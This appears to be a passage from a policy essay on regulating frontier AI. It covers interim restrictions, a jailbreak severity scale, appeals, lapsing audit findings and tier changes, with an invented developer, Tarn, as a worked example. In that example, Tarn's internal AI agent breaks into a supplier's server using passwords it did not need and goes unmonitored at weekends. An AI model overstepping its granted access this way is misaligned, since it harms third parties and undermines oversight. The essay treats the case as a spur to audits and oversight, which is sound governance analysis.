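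The government finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. In November, despite an earlier agreement, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

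Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers might learn from them. But it could keep the questions secret and still publish the passing score, the deadlines and the procedure for appeals.

### Interim measures, time limits and appeals

An interim measure limits the danger while a regulator finds out whether an alarm is real. It should be as narrow as safety allows. Since its return, Fable has passed blocked requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A regulator could order a similar arrangement for all of a model's hacking-related requests and leave its other uses unchanged. This wouldn't help if a jailbreak also fooled the filter that recognises such requests. In that case, the regulator could limit the model to verified customers for a few days.

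Regulators also need an agreed way to judge how bad a fault is. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find or obtain it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first criterion. A published scale like this would let a regulator reserve emergency measures for the worst cases. But the companies benefit from low scores, so the regulator should do the scoring.

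Every interim measure should have an end date. Ball notes that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 19-day withdrawal uses up about 16 percent of it. A restriction should expire after, say, 14 days unless the regulator renews it with written reasons. Days when a developer withholds evidence must not count toward that limit, because otherwise the developer could wait for the restriction to expire.

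A developer also needs a way to appeal. The Center for American Progress would give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict models, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. Congress could override a restriction that lasted for months, but a 19-day one would probably end before it voted. A small technical panel that had no part in the original decision could rule within a week, and its ruling could then be challenged in court. The restriction should usually stay in force during the appeal if the possible harm is irreversible.

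### When audit findings lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit finding should lapse when a key assumption behind it fails, so one finding can lapse while others remain in force. For example, an auditor might find that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, assuming it has no internet access and its filter stays the same. If the developer connects the model to the internet, that finding lapses, but a finding about how the company protects the model from theft may still hold.

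If a developer updates a system every week and each update has a 5 percent chance of breaking an assumption behind a finding, the finding has a 26 percent chance of still being valid after six months and a 7 percent chance after a year. A yearly audit is therefore not enough for a system that changes this often. The developer should have to check each update against the list of assumptions and report any assumption that no longer holds.

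A lapsed finding means that nobody has verified the system's safety in its present form, not that the system is dangerous. The regulator could give the developer 30 days to renew the finding or, if the finding concerned a catastrophic risk, require the developer to undo the change in the meantime.

### Conditions for moving down

Moving a system to a lighter tier should take longer than moving it to a stricter one, because wrongly relaxing oversight of a dangerous system can do far more damage than inspecting a safe one for a few extra months. But it has to be possible, because a developer whose system can never leave the strict tier has less reason to fix the faults that put it there.

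A clean record is weak evidence by itself. If a badly run system causes a noticeable incident once a year on average, and incidents occur independently, it has a 37 percent chance of getting through one year without an incident and a 5 percent chance of getting through three. A regulator that doesn't want to wait three years should ask for positive evidence, such as repeated tests, proof that the developer has removed a dangerous tool, or a high detection rate for staged incidents.

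### An illustration with an imaginary developer

The company Tarn and all the days and thresholds in this illustration are invented. The scheme has a light tier with self-reporting, a middle tier with outside tests of each release (roughly AAL-1), and a strict tier with deep audits (roughly AAL-2).

| Day | Event | Access granted | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tarn releases a coding model in the light tier | The regulator reads Tarn's reports | Tarn, using published criteria |
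| 120 | An update lets the model run programs. In a compulsory retest it scores 6 out of 10 for hacking, above the threshold of 5 | The regulator gets the test records within two days | Nobody: the score moves the model to the middle tier |
| 122–142 | Outside testers confirm the score, and Tarn releases the update | The model with and without its safeguards | The regulator chooses the testers and approves the release |
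| 204 | Tarn reports that an agent it uses internally broke into a supplier's server | Tarn preserves its logs and gives the regulator a hash of them | Nobody: the report starts a 14-day ban on internet access for Tarn's agents |
| 207 | The regulator confirms the break-in, orders a deep audit and extends the ban by up to 60 days | Transcripts of the incident and the supplier's records | The chief inspector, in writing |
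| 210–217 | Tarn appeals. The panel upholds the audit but lets agents visit a list of approved sites | The panel sees the same evidence | Three experts who had no part in the order |
| 218–260 | Auditors find that the agent had passwords it didn't need and that nobody monitored it at weekends | Training logs, some model internals and staff | The regulator moves the model to the strict tier |
| 270 | Auditors confirm that Tarn has fixed both faults, and the ban ends | Repeat tests and monitoring records | The regulator |
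| 640 | After a year without incidents and two clean audits, Tarn applies to move down. Its monitoring has caught 46 of 50 staged incidents | A fresh test of the model | The regulator has 30 days to answer |
| 665 | The model returns to the middle tier | Outside tests of each release and one unannounced check a year | The regulator, with published reasons |

The model doesn't return to self-reporting, because it still scores above the hacking threshold. If Tarn later gives its agents access to new systems, the findings that supported the move no longer apply.

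Now suppose the report on day 204 is a false alarm. Tarn's monitoring software has flagged a break-in, and the ban starts as before. On day 206 the supplier shows the regulator a contract in which it hired Tarn to test that server's security. The regulator compares the contract with the server's records and lifts the ban on day 207. The model stays in the middle tier. The regulator doesn't count the alarm against Tarn, because doing so might lead Tarn to wait until it was certain before reporting the next one. The mistake restricts internet access for three days. The restriction would have lasted 56 days if the ban had stayed in place until the end of a deep audit on day 260.

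In another version the break-in is real, but on day 208 Tarn refuses to open its logs, saying they contain customers' secrets. On day 210 the regulator offers managed access, in which auditors read the logs on Tarn's premises with customers' names hidden. Tarn refuses again on day 212. The regulator provisionally moves the model to the strict tier, pauses the time limit on the internet ban and asks a judge for a warrant. The judge grants it on day 226, and the auditors enter the next day. They first compare the logs with the hash from day 204 to check for alterations. An audit of the same length would end on day 269, nine days later than in the original version.

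Tarn's refusal doesn't prove that it is hiding something illegal, but the regulator can keep the restrictions in place without that proof. The penalty for refusing should be at least as heavy as the penalty for the worst violation an audit might uncover. Otherwise, a guilty company would be better off refusing.

If Tarn were a state under an international agreement, no judge could order it to admit the auditors. The agreement would have to specify in advance how the other parties could respond, such as by suspending their own limits after 14 days. A state hiding a serious violation might still prefer that response to an inspection.
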